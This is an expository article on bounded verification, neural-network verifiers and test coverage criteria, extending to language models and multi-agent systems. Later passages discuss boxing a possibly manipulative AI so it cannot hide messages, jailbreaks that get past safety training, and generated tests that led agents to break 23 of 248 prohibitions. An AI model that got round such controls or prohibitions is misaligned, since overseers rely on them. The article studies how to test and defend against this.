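### Choosing a bound without a proof

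Software often has to work for inputs of any size, in which case a bound on input size matters as much as a bound on steps. In *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*, Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023) study programs that go through an array, a numbered row of stored values. They want to show, by checking only certain array lengths, that a program never touches memory outside an array of any length. Their thresholds cover simple classes of programs that neither request nor release memory as they run.

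Suppose a loop runs through positions 0 to *n* − 1 of an array of length *n*, and at each position *i* reads the value at *i* + *z*, where *z* is a fixed whole number. With an empty array it reads nothing. With one element it reads position *z*, which is inside the array only if *z* is 0. The loop stays inside longer arrays under the same condition, so checking length 1 determines whether it does so at every length. This conclusion depends on the program's code, and it would fail if the loop treated arrays of length 1,000 differently.

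Chip designers often have to approve part of a design even though the search has not reached a proven threshold. They argue instead that the search went deep enough for that part, based on how long a request takes to pass through it and how long each queue takes to fill, and they check that the search covered those situations. They may also insert faults to see whether the search finds them.

For a queue with 16 places that receives at most one item per clock cycle, a search of 10 cycles gives no evidence about overflow, because the queue cannot be full by then. A search of 40 cycles is much more convincing, but only if the designers have accounted for everything that takes time. If they forgot a timer that runs out after 65,536 cycles, the search would miss any overflow that happens only after that.

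The design-checking tool Alloy checks a design in every case up to a chosen size, for instance with at most three users and three files. Its developer, Daniel Jackson, defends this practice in *Software Abstractions* (2006) with a more general argument, the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most faults show up in small cases. If a design lets strangers read private files, two users and one file are usually enough to reveal the fault.

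The hypothesis is an empirical conjecture about the faults people tend to make, while a completeness threshold is proved for a particular system. The conjecture is often right, and searching all small cases can find faults that a few hand-picked tests would miss. But even if it holds for 99% of faults, an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a particular design contains one of the others.

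The sequence of sums shows how this can go wrong. If a computer stores the terms as signed 64-bit integers, the first 92 are correct, but the 93rd, about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, is too large and wraps round to a negative number. The bet is also weaker against someone who hides a fault on purpose, because that person can choose a trigger beyond any bound the testers are likely to try.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

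A project from October 2026 produced proofs about real software that hold for inputs up to a certain size. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests them by feeding them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

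EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a project covering 239 of the small test programs that pass inputs to the libraries. The project turned each test into a statement that the compiled program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks, and Claude repaired some of the bugs it found.

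The guarantee applies to a single-threaded program running on a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, Linux and a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover parts of a library that the test programs never call. A function that returns a wrong answer without crashing would satisfy it.

Enumeration could not have produced these proofs, because the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Unrolling is also unrealistic, because a program that reads such an input byte by byte goes through its loop tens of millions of times. A proof on this scale needs invariants, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the input", which explain why the code is safe. The proofs are still extremely long. The total in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, averages about 750,000 lines per test program. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody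 needs to read them, but people do need to check the statements that Claude proved and the model of the computer.

Covering larger inputs would require a proof that treats the input size as a variable with no upper limit. The invariant about the reading position would carry over. Other parts might not, because a large enough input would exceed any fixed amount of memory, and the proof would have to show that the program safely handles running out. A program might also store the input's length as a 32-bit number, which holds values up to about four billion. Such a program could be safe at 64 megabytes but crash at five gigabytes, in which case no proof would be possible until someone changed the code. Another route would be a theorem like those for array programs, showing that any crash on a large input implies a crash on a small one.

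Machine-written proofs can also support much stronger claims than that a program won't crash. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the unmodified code. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which people have to trust.

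### Where a threshold comes from

A search that finds nothing in 60 steps does not show whether the completeness threshold is 50 steps or five million. Engineers can learn the threshold only from the system's structure: how many states it has, how the transitions connect them, or how a loop uses its array. A bounded search therefore counts as a proof only when it relies on a structural fact, the completeness threshold.

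For some AI systems this fact is easy to establish but of little practical use. Suppose a language model's only memory is the text of the current conversation, each step adds one token, and the conversation ends at 200,000 tokens. Any text it can reach is at most 200,000 steps away, which gives a threshold without any calculation. But every step in the unrolled formula would contain a copy of the entire network, with billions of weights. If the model can also save files and read them later, those files are part of its state, and the length of the conversation no longer limits how many steps a failure might take.

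## Verifying neural networks over continuous input ranges

Checking every input worked for the aircraft networks because a rounding step left only 860,672 possible inputs. Without that step, each measurement can take any value in a range, so the inputs can't all be listed. A neural-network verifier can still cover the whole range by starting from it and calculating, layer by layer, which values each unit could take.

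### Bounds from layer to layer

A typical unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, most commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Both the sum and the function can also be computed on ranges. If *a* lies between 1 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 3, then *a* − *b* lies between −2 and 2, and ReLU(*a* − *b*) between 0 and 2. Continuing to the last layer gives a range that must contain every output. If everything in that range meets the specification, the network meets it for every input in the starting range. This method is called bound propagation, and the version that keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit is called interval arithmetic.

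The ranges are often too wide. Take two units that receive the same input *x*, between −1 and 1, and a network that subtracts one from the other:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output *y* is always 0, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds on their difference are 0 − 1 and 1 − 0. An output of −1 would require *x* to be 1 in the second term and at most 0 in the first. Interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it tracks the range of each term but not the fact that both terms use the same *x*. If the specification requires *y* to stay below 0.7, the network meets it, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it.

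*DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) calls a verifier sound if every system it declares safe is safe, and complete if it finds every fault. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes can't determine whether a system is safe.

Some researchers deliberately ignore that parts of a network share an input. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) gives an example in which two parts depend on the same yes-or-no input and always add up to 1. If the input can take a different value in each part, the sum can fall to −4. With this simplification, the method rejects some true conclusions, but every conclusion it accepts is still correct, and it can analyse the parts separately, which is much faster.

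### Splitting at zero

To compute *y* exactly, the verifier first splits the input range at 0, where both units switch on. For *x* between −1 and 0, both terms are 0, so *y* is 0. For *x* between 0 and 1, both terms equal *x*, but interval arithmetic would again subtract one range from another and return −1 to 1. The verifier therefore has to treat *x* as a symbol and compute *x* − *x*, which is 0. The two halves cover the whole range, so *y* is always 0.

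Symbolic bounds help even before any split. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) lies between the lines *x*/2 and (*x* + 1)/2. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves 1/2, so *y* lies between −1/2 and 1/2, which proves that it stays below 0.7. The choice of lower line matters, because a slope of 0 or 1 would also be valid but would give −1 to 1 again. The CROWN family of verifiers, which Refaeli and colleagues describe as the state of the art, uses such lines, and its newer members search for the best slopes automatically.

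To prove that *y* stays below 0.1, a verifier using these lines has to split the problem into parts. The general procedure, branch and bound, computes bounds for a region of inputs and sets the region aside if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it divides the region and repeats the process on each part. It can divide a region by cutting the input range, or by picking a unit that might be on or off and treating the two cases separately. Once the state of every ReLU unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods give an exact answer. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and enough time.

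Verification can take an enormous amount of time because every undecided unit can double the number of cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, 30 give up to about a billion, and the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network could give 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. But most combinations never occur. In a network with one input and a single layer of 300 units, each unit switches at most once as the input increases, so there are at most 301 pieces. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite similar results for more realistic networks, in which the number of pieces grows as a power of the number of units rather than exponentially. Good bounds also settle many cases at once.

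### The 2026 competition

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, one of the first tools designed to verify neural networks exhaustively. It adapted the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, and delayed splitting each unit into separate cases for as long as possible. Verifying the original properties of the ACAS Xu networks took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In the field's 2026 annual competition, three tools solved all 186 such problems within the limit of 116 seconds each.

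Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results. Each question consists of a network, a range of inputs and a rule for the outputs. A tool has to prove the rule or produce an input that breaks it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its results varied widely between types of network:

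| Networks | Weights | Questions solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of these questions involve the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the winner solved 91%. A deliberately simple entry that propagates bounds but never splits solved 46%, so much of the winner's advantage probably comes from splitting.

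The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are smaller, but their operations are harder to enclose between straight lines. The transformers had already been cut down to two or three layers for the test, and images that a basic verifier could handle had been left out. Current language models use the same basic design but have at least a thousand times as many weights, and usually far more.

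A question can also count as solved without a checked proof. If tools disagree, the organisers accept a counterexample only after running the network on it, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool refutes it. On the transformers, the tenth-placed tool overall, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. All 200 counted because nobody produced a counterexample. But the proposers had removed images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample, and they warn that the test may therefore fail to expose faulty verifiers. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other networks.

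Most of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. The winner received one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none and solved 3,108 questions, although its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers eventually want every tool to output proofs that another program can check.

### Near one input, or everywhere

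Most of the image questions concern local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every small change to one particular image. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each from 0 to 255. If each value may change by up to two levels in either direction, a single proof can cover 5<sup>3072</sup> images, or about 10<sup>2147</sup>, which is far too many to check one by one. These are still only about one in 10<sup>5251</sup> of all possible images of that size.

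A local proof also doesn't show that the answer is right, since a network that calls every image a cat is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore count the test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can also prove robustness. One network that Ladner and colleagues describe, trained to make such proofs easier, correctly classified 83.54% of 10,000 unaltered test images. Of the 10,000, 66.04% were both classified correctly and proved robust, and the verifier ran out of time on 6.58%. The 66.04% is exact for these images, but applying it to new photographs is induction, as it is with an ordinary test score.

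No useful classifier can be robust everywhere. If a picture of a cat is gradually changed into a picture of a dog, the classifier's answer has to change at some point, and two almost identical images on either side of that point get different answers. A claim about all inputs therefore has to be about something other than this kind of robustness.

For example, one set of questions in the competition concerns controllers for systems whose state consists of two to six numbers, such as a position and a speed. A second network, the safety certificate, marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove, for every state within fixed limits, that the marked states obey the safety rule and that the controller always leads from one marked state to another. The marked states then form an invariant, so a proof about a single step covers any number of steps from a marked state. Three tools answered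 all 12 questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The networks had no more than about 4,000 weights, and the proofs assume that the equations describing the system's motion are correct.

### Why no verifier is always fast

Another set of questions, which Manino built by turning 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, shows why verification is hard in principle. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One half of the network checks the formula's conditions, and the other half detects inputs that lie strictly between 0 and 1. An input that passes the first half's check without triggering the second half is a solution to the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast SAT solver. This makes verification NP-hard, as Katz and colleagues showed in 2017, so no verifier can be fast on every network unless P equals NP. That result concerns the worst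 case, and four tools still solved all 100 of Manino's questions, which had up to 100 variables.

Making networks narrow does not help. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that verification is just as hard for networks with only four units per layer. They also studied what happens when a network's output becomes its next input, as in a controller that acts many times a second. The question is whether the system can ever enter a forbidden region, and its difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

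- If the question writes out the limit as tally marks, so that its length grows with the number of steps, the problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as SAT.
- If the limit is an ordinary number, 13 digits are enough to ask about a trillion steps. The problem is then NEXP-complete, and no algorithm can solve it in time that grows as a fixed power of the question's length, even if P equals NP.
- Without a limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

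For the proof, Bournez and colleagues built networks that simulate Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Two of each network's four numbers store the machine's memory and current state in their digits, so deciding whether the network ever enters a certain region amounts to deciding whether a program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can always do. But verifiers check solid regions of inputs, and most points in such a region don't represent any memory contents. The network therefore uses its fourth number as a flag, which rises above 0 and stays there as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit.

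The undecidability depends on exact arithmetic. A computer that stores four 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible states, so a completeness threshold exists, although it is far too large to be useful. The results also concern networks in general, so engineers can still design a particular controller together with an invariant that makes its safety easy to check.

### A formula for harm

Faster verifiers would not be enough to prove that a language model never writes anything harmful. The obstacle is the specification:

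1. A verifier can only prove statements that someone has written as a formula about the network's inputs and outputs.
2. The inputs and outputs of a language model are sequences of tokens.
3. A proof that the model never writes harmful text therefore needs a formula that separates harmful sequences from harmless ones.
4. Nobody has such a formula.

For an aircraft network, the formula is easy to write, for example "the score for turning left is better than the other four". Harm is harder to specify because it depends on facts outside the text. The same paragraph about a lethal dose can help a nurse prevent an accident or help someone else commit murder. If the tokens are identical in both cases, no formula about the tokens alone can distinguish them.

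Developers can instead prove that a model satisfies a precise substitute for the safety property they care about. One substitute is a rule that the model must never output a particular password, but the model could still spell the password backwards. Another uses a second network trained to recognise harmful text. A proof could show that this classifier never flags the model's answers, but every error of the classifier would carry over into the guarantee.

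The inputs are also hard to specify, as the competition's sentence classifiers show. One of them recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers generated variants of each question by changing letters and words or by having a language model rephrase it. Another program converted each variant into 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Across this task and a medical one, the winner proved 418 of the 1,080 claims and refuted the other 662. But a counterexample may be a point in the box that doesn't correspond to any sentence, and because the box is built from examples, a proof that covers all of it may still miss a rephrasing that nobody generated.

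### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes specifying a system's effects on the world instead of its outputs. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. For an AI system that operates the switches of a power grid, the world model would calculate the load on each line for any switch setting, and the specification would set a limit for each load. Harm can then be expressed as a formula, because the world model translates actions into physical quantities.

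Andrew Dickson objects that such a proof covers only the model of the world, which will always be a rough approximation. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its software would run correctly, but they had no proof that it would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop it. An accurate model would also need precise data about the world's initial state.

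Nora Ammann, who co-authored the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, argues in the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model need not be exact and only has to overestimate what could happen. For example, a model that correctly predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is good enough if the danger starts at 60. The proposal doesn't promise a failure rate of zero either, as Agustin Martinez Suñe also points out in a reply to Dickson. A specification can, for instance, allow a 1% chance that a part overheats.

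This is the same idea as bound propagation, where a range may be too wide but must never be too narrow. The difference is that we can prove that ReLU(*x*) never exceeds (*x* + 1)/2 for *x* between −1 and 1, but only observation can show that a model of the world leaves nothing out. In Ammann's example from biology, guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people would mean checking every protein it codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This cautious test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The guarantee fails if there is another way into the cell or if the calculation for one pair is wrong. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk that Ammann's post responds to, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that such proofs would require biology and quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

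Ammann also suggests monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup controller when observations depart from the model. The verifier would then only have to prove that the backup can still take over during the next few steps. A critic of Ammann's post likes the monitoring but goes too far in thinking that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The proof shows only that the system is safe if the model is right, and monitoring tests the model, although it can detect some errors too late.

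People are harder to model than power grids. The proposal is meant for AI systems capable enough to manipulate the people who talk to them, and another comment on the post asks how anyone could put a sound bound on human psychology. Ammann's approach is to keep such a system away from people and let through only answers that are provably correct and unique, such as the prime factors of a number. The system can only give the factors or decline, so it cannot hide a message in its wording. Most useful work, such as a business plan, has many acceptable versions. Ammann suggests limiting how much choice the system has there, and concedes that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable.

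The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected AI to get better at writing proofs but thought the harder work came earlier, in modelling and specification, where help might arrive too late. Ammann pointed to AI's rapid progress in formal mathematics and proposed assistants that draft world models and look for surprising consequences, with human experts checking the result. The AI-written proofs of 2026, for 123 software libraries and for the code behind Signal, support Ammann on the proofs. The dispute about models remains open because a processor is unusually easy to describe, since it is built to a written design, and nobody has a comparable document for a cell or a crowd.

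The proposal is therefore strongest for software. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann expects verified infrastructure to limit the damage that a hostile AI system could do. If a proof rules out memory errors in a server, no AI system can exploit such an error to break in. The proof also doesn't require a formal definition of harmful text.

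## Coverage criteria and the inputs they leave out

Developers prove only a small part of the world's software correct. For the rest, they run a finite number of tests and must decide whether they have tested enough. A coverage criterion is a rule that specifies which parts of a program, or which combinations of inputs, a test set must exercise to count as adequate.

### When passing a finite test set would be a proof

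Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that a finite test set can show the absence of errors if it satisfies a criterion that is both valid and reliable. A criterion is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one test set satisfying the criterion exposes it. It is reliable if the test sets satisfying it either all pass or all fail.

Suppose a criterion is both valid and reliable, and a program passes a test set that satisfies it. If the program contained an error, it would fail some test set that satisfies the criterion, because the criterion is valid. It would then fail every such test set, because the criterion is reliable. But it passed one, so the program is correct.

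Running every input is the only criterion with both properties for every program. If a test set leaves out even one input, some possible program is wrong only on that input. Whether a smaller test set is enough therefore depends on the program, and the theorem is useful only if one can show that the criterion is reliable for that program.

### Statements, branches and conditions

Suppose a filter must refuse any unapproved command that deletes files or sends data out. Let A mean that the command deletes files, B that it sends data out, and C that nobody has approved it. The filter should refuse if (A or B) and C. The programmer mistakenly writes "exclusive or" (xor), which is true when exactly one of A and B is true, so the program refuses if (A xor B) and C.

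Three common criteria are:

- Statement coverage: the tests run every statement in the program.
- Branch coverage, or decision coverage: every decision comes out both ways.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): in addition, the tests show for each condition in a decision that changing it alone can change the outcome.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst) explains that the aviation software standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for software at level A, its most critical level.

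Two tests give the filter full statement and branch coverage, one with a command it refuses and one with a command it runs. MC/DC requires at least four tests. The table marks one set of four that meets it, with T for true and F for false.

| A, B, C | Correct action | Program's action | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | Refuse | **Run** | No |
| TTF | Run | Run | No |
| TFT | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
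| TFF | Run | Run | Yes |
| FTT | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| FTF | Run | Run | No |
| FFT | Run | Run | Yes |
| FFF | Run | Run | No |

TFT and FFT differ only in A, FTT and FFT only in B, and TFT and TFF only in C. The two inputs in each pair lead to different actions, so the four tests satisfy MC/DC. The filter passes all four, but it still runs the most dangerous kind of command, an unapproved one that both deletes files and sends data out. Testing all eight inputs would have exposed the error.

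MC/DC is valid for this program but not reliable. Six sets of four tests satisfy it, and four of those sets include TTT. But if the testers choose tests from the specification instead of the code, only two sets of four tests satisfy MC/DC, and neither includes TTT.

Aviation developers write their tests from the requirements, and a NASA paper explains why they then measure coverage on the code. The tests show that the program does what it should, and the coverage shows that no untested code remains that might do something else. This combination is good at finding code that no requirement calls for. The filter passes both checks because it has no extra code, only a wrong operator.

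The result can also depend on how a program is written, which Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2014) investigate in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*. Suppose the filter first stores A xor B as D and then evaluates `D and C`. Now TTF, FTF, TFT and FFT satisfy MC/DC. In the first test, D is wrong, but the command has approval, so the filter correctly runs it and the error stays hidden. These tests would not satisfy MC/DC for the one-line version, although both versions behave identically.

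### The uniformity premise

Every coverage criterion divides the inputs into cells and requires a test from each. With branch coverage, for example, all inputs that take the same branch form a cell. Concluding from one passing test that the program also handles the rest of the cell correctly requires the uniformity premise that it handles either all inputs in the cell correctly or none of them. Weyuker and colleagues, who extended Goodenough and Gerhart's theory, call a cell with this property a revealing subdomain. If such cells cover the whole domain and one test from each passes, the program is correct.

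The filter violates the premise. It runs the command for six of the eight inputs, and branch coverage puts those six in one cell. Running the command is correct for five of them and wrong for TTT.

Tests cannot establish uniformity unless they try every input, because uniformity is a premise about the inputs they leave out. Support for it has to come from the program's structure. Suppose a bank charges 2% on transfers of 1,000 or more and a flat fee of 30 on smaller ones. A programmer can see that the code for large transfers multiplies the amount by a fixed rate, as the specification requires. If the arithmetic is exact, one correct result for a transfer of 2,000 then proves that the rate is right for every amount that reaches this code.

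But if the code applies the lower rate only to transfers of *more than* 1,000, someone who sends exactly 1,000 pays 30 instead of 20. Tests with 500 and 2,000 cover both branches and pass. Because this mistake is common, experienced testers also test the values on either side of a boundary.

In hand-written code, the premise that inputs in the same branch behave alike is often roughly true. Programmers think in cases, and the same few operations handle every input in a case, so a wrong rate or a missing step usually affects many inputs at once. Readers can also see from the conditions in the code which inputs belong to a branch. The theorem that let arrays of length 1 stand for arrays of every length is a rare example where researchers proved this uniformity instead of assuming it.

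### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Combinatorial testing targets failures like the filter's, which occur only when several conditions coincide. A test set has *t*-way coverage if every combination of values of any *t* factors occurs in at least one test. The four MC/DC tests lack even 2-way coverage, because A and B are never both true. Two other sets of four tests have it, but only one includes TTT, and the other (TTF, TFT, FTT and FFF) misses the error. The failure depends on all three factors, so only 3-way coverage is certain to find it, which here means testing all eight inputs.

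The savings are much larger with more factors. A program with 20 on/off settings has 1,048,576 configurations. There are 77,520 ways to choose four settings and give them values, but each test covers 4,845 of these, so fewer than 200 well-chosen tests are enough for 4-way coverage.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, report how many factors real failures involve. In a NASA application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. In every kind of software studied, four to six factors were enough to trigger all the failures. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that testing only pairs can miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more.

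The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls 4-way to 6-way testing "effectively exhaustive", but its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that such testing is not guaranteed to find every defect. If all of a program's failures involve at most *t* factors, *t*-way coverage is about as good as trying everything, but nobody can learn from the tests whether this condition holds.

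The evidence for it comes from six studies of medical devices, a browser, a server and other software. Kuhn lists them in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* and calls them "certainly not conclusive". One used errors that researchers had inserted. The others counted failures that someone had noticed, which favours simple failures. A failure that needs 12 particular on/off settings occurs in only one of 4,096 random configurations, so many programs could have such a failure and it would still rarely appear in the records.

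Combinatorial testing also needs the uniformity premise. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Pairwise tests find it only if the testers included values in those ranges, and testers cannot include every number.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random test sets of different sizes from the developers' tests and measured how many artificial faults, such as a reversed condition, each set detected.

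When test sets of all sizes were compared together, those with higher coverage found more faults, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger test sets have higher coverage and would find more faults anyway. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, while for the document library Apache POI it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85. Statement coverage, decision coverage and a stricter criterion related to MC/DC ranked the test sets almost identically.

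Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage shows where tests are missing but high coverage does not show that the tests are good. They also suggest that the MC/DC requirement in aviation may raise costs without raising quality. Their data hardly support that suggestion, because even the developers' complete test sets reached only 9% to 70% coverage on the strictest criterion, which leaves little evidence about test sets that fully satisfy it.

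Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) later proposed estimating how likely an adequate test set is to detect a given fault. Testers who pick at random from the six smallest MC/DC sets for the code have a two-in-three chance of detecting the filter's wrong operator, but no chance if they pick from the two smallest sets for the specification.

### Neuron coverage

Statement coverage is of little use for neural networks. The software that runs a network does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a few inputs run nearly every line. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposes neuron coverage instead, the share of units whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In three networks that recognise handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units.

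A small network shows what this measure can miss. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and suppose the network should compute "A or B" but has learned

y = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

The input (1, 0) activates the first unit and (0, 1) the second. Both give the correct answer, 1, and neuron coverage is 100%. But (1, 1) gives 0, which is the filter's error again. Another network computes the same four answers with three units:

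y = ReLU(A) + ReLU(B) − 2 ReLU(A + B − 1)

Only the input (1, 1) activates the third unit, so full neuron coverage requires testing that input, which exposes the error. Whether neuron coverage exposes the error depends on how training happened to arrange the units.

The on/off patterns that verifiers use to split up a ReLU network would make better cells, because the network is linear within each one. But a network can have far too many patterns to test. Neuron coverage requires only that each unit be on in at least one test, so an ACAS Xu network needs at most 300 tests, one per unit, and almost all of the combinations can go untested.

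Researchers have tried to design coverage criteria that leave out fewer inputs. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a version of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), but it covers only pairs of units in neighbouring layers. For each pair, a test must show that a change of sign in one unit changes the sign of the other.

Neuron coverage has performed poorly in experiments. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% coverage, and reports that unusual behaviour can still appear after that. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues found that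 generating tests to raise coverage detected fewer defects and produced less natural inputs.

### Coverage inside a language model

Tests on language models gave similar results. In *Antidote or Placebo*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one that kept the model's answer the same and one that changed it. In one example, the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" made no difference, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed the answer.

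A useful coverage measure should rise much more when testers add texts that cause errors than when they add harmless ones, but on average the measures rose only 0.32% more. One measure counts the units that an input pushes outside their usual range. In BERT-type models, harmless changes raised it by 19.3 percentage points and harmful ones by 19.8. In T5-type models, harmless changes raised it more than harmful ones. The measures were better at recognising variety, correctly ranking sets of different texts above sets of near-copies in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks.

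Most units in a language model have little to do with safety, so *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage only on the 64 directions along which a model's activations vary most across a sample of 100 harmful prompts. Its measures include how many of these directions a test set activates and how many of the 2,016 possible pairs it activates together, which is 2-way coverage applied to the inside of a model.

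When Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones, average neuron-level coverage rose by 21.56% on one benchmark and 43.26% on another, even though the added prompts did not improve the safety test. The new measure rose by only 0.76% on the first benchmark. When they added successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training, the new measure rose by 17.89% on the second benchmark and neuron-level coverage rose by 12.89%, but on the first benchmark the new measure rose less than neuron-level coverage.

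The new measure also cannot show that a safety test is complete. With Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, ordinary harmful requests from the first benchmark already activated almost all the pairs, and adding successful jailbreaks raised pair coverage by only 0.01%. A test set could therefore have nearly full coverage and contain none of the prompts that defeat the model. The 64 directions also come from known kinds of harmful requests, and there is no particular reason to expect them to register something like sabotage during an ordinary programming task.

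### Coverage of agents

An agent carries out tasks using a language model and tools. Much of it is ordinary code, known as the harness, that reads the model's output, calls the tools and enforces restrictions. The older coverage criteria apply directly to this code. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the parts of ten widely used harnesses that depend on the model's output. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in those parts, and detected 34% of artificial faults. Line coverage ranged from 5% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% for Kimi Code, a coding agent.

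The tests covered code with a fixed input format better than code that handles open-ended output. Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that writes tests for such code, and it found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. It detected only 43 of 250 past bugs in the harnesses, but the best competing tool detected two. Low coverage was a useful warning here, as Inozemtseva and Holmes would have expected.

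By contrast, no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for an agent's behaviour, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for systems in which several agents work together. It represents each system as a graph of agents, tools, permissions, prohibitions and hand-overs, and requires a test for every element. By this standard, a small airline service with three agents and two tools needs 13 tests, including one that tries to get the agent for general questions to change a passenger's seat.

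Across ten systems, Kahani and Bagherzadeh's generated tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted uses of a tool and 36 of 48 hand-overs. They also led agents to violate 23 of 248 prohibitions. Each violation is solid evidence because it is a counterexample. The other 225 prohibitions were shown to hold only in the conversations tested. A cell here contains every conversation that might lead a certain agent to use a certain tool, and nothing in the graph implies that an agent that avoids the tool in one of these conversations will avoid it in all of them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge that full coverage does not guarantee safety.

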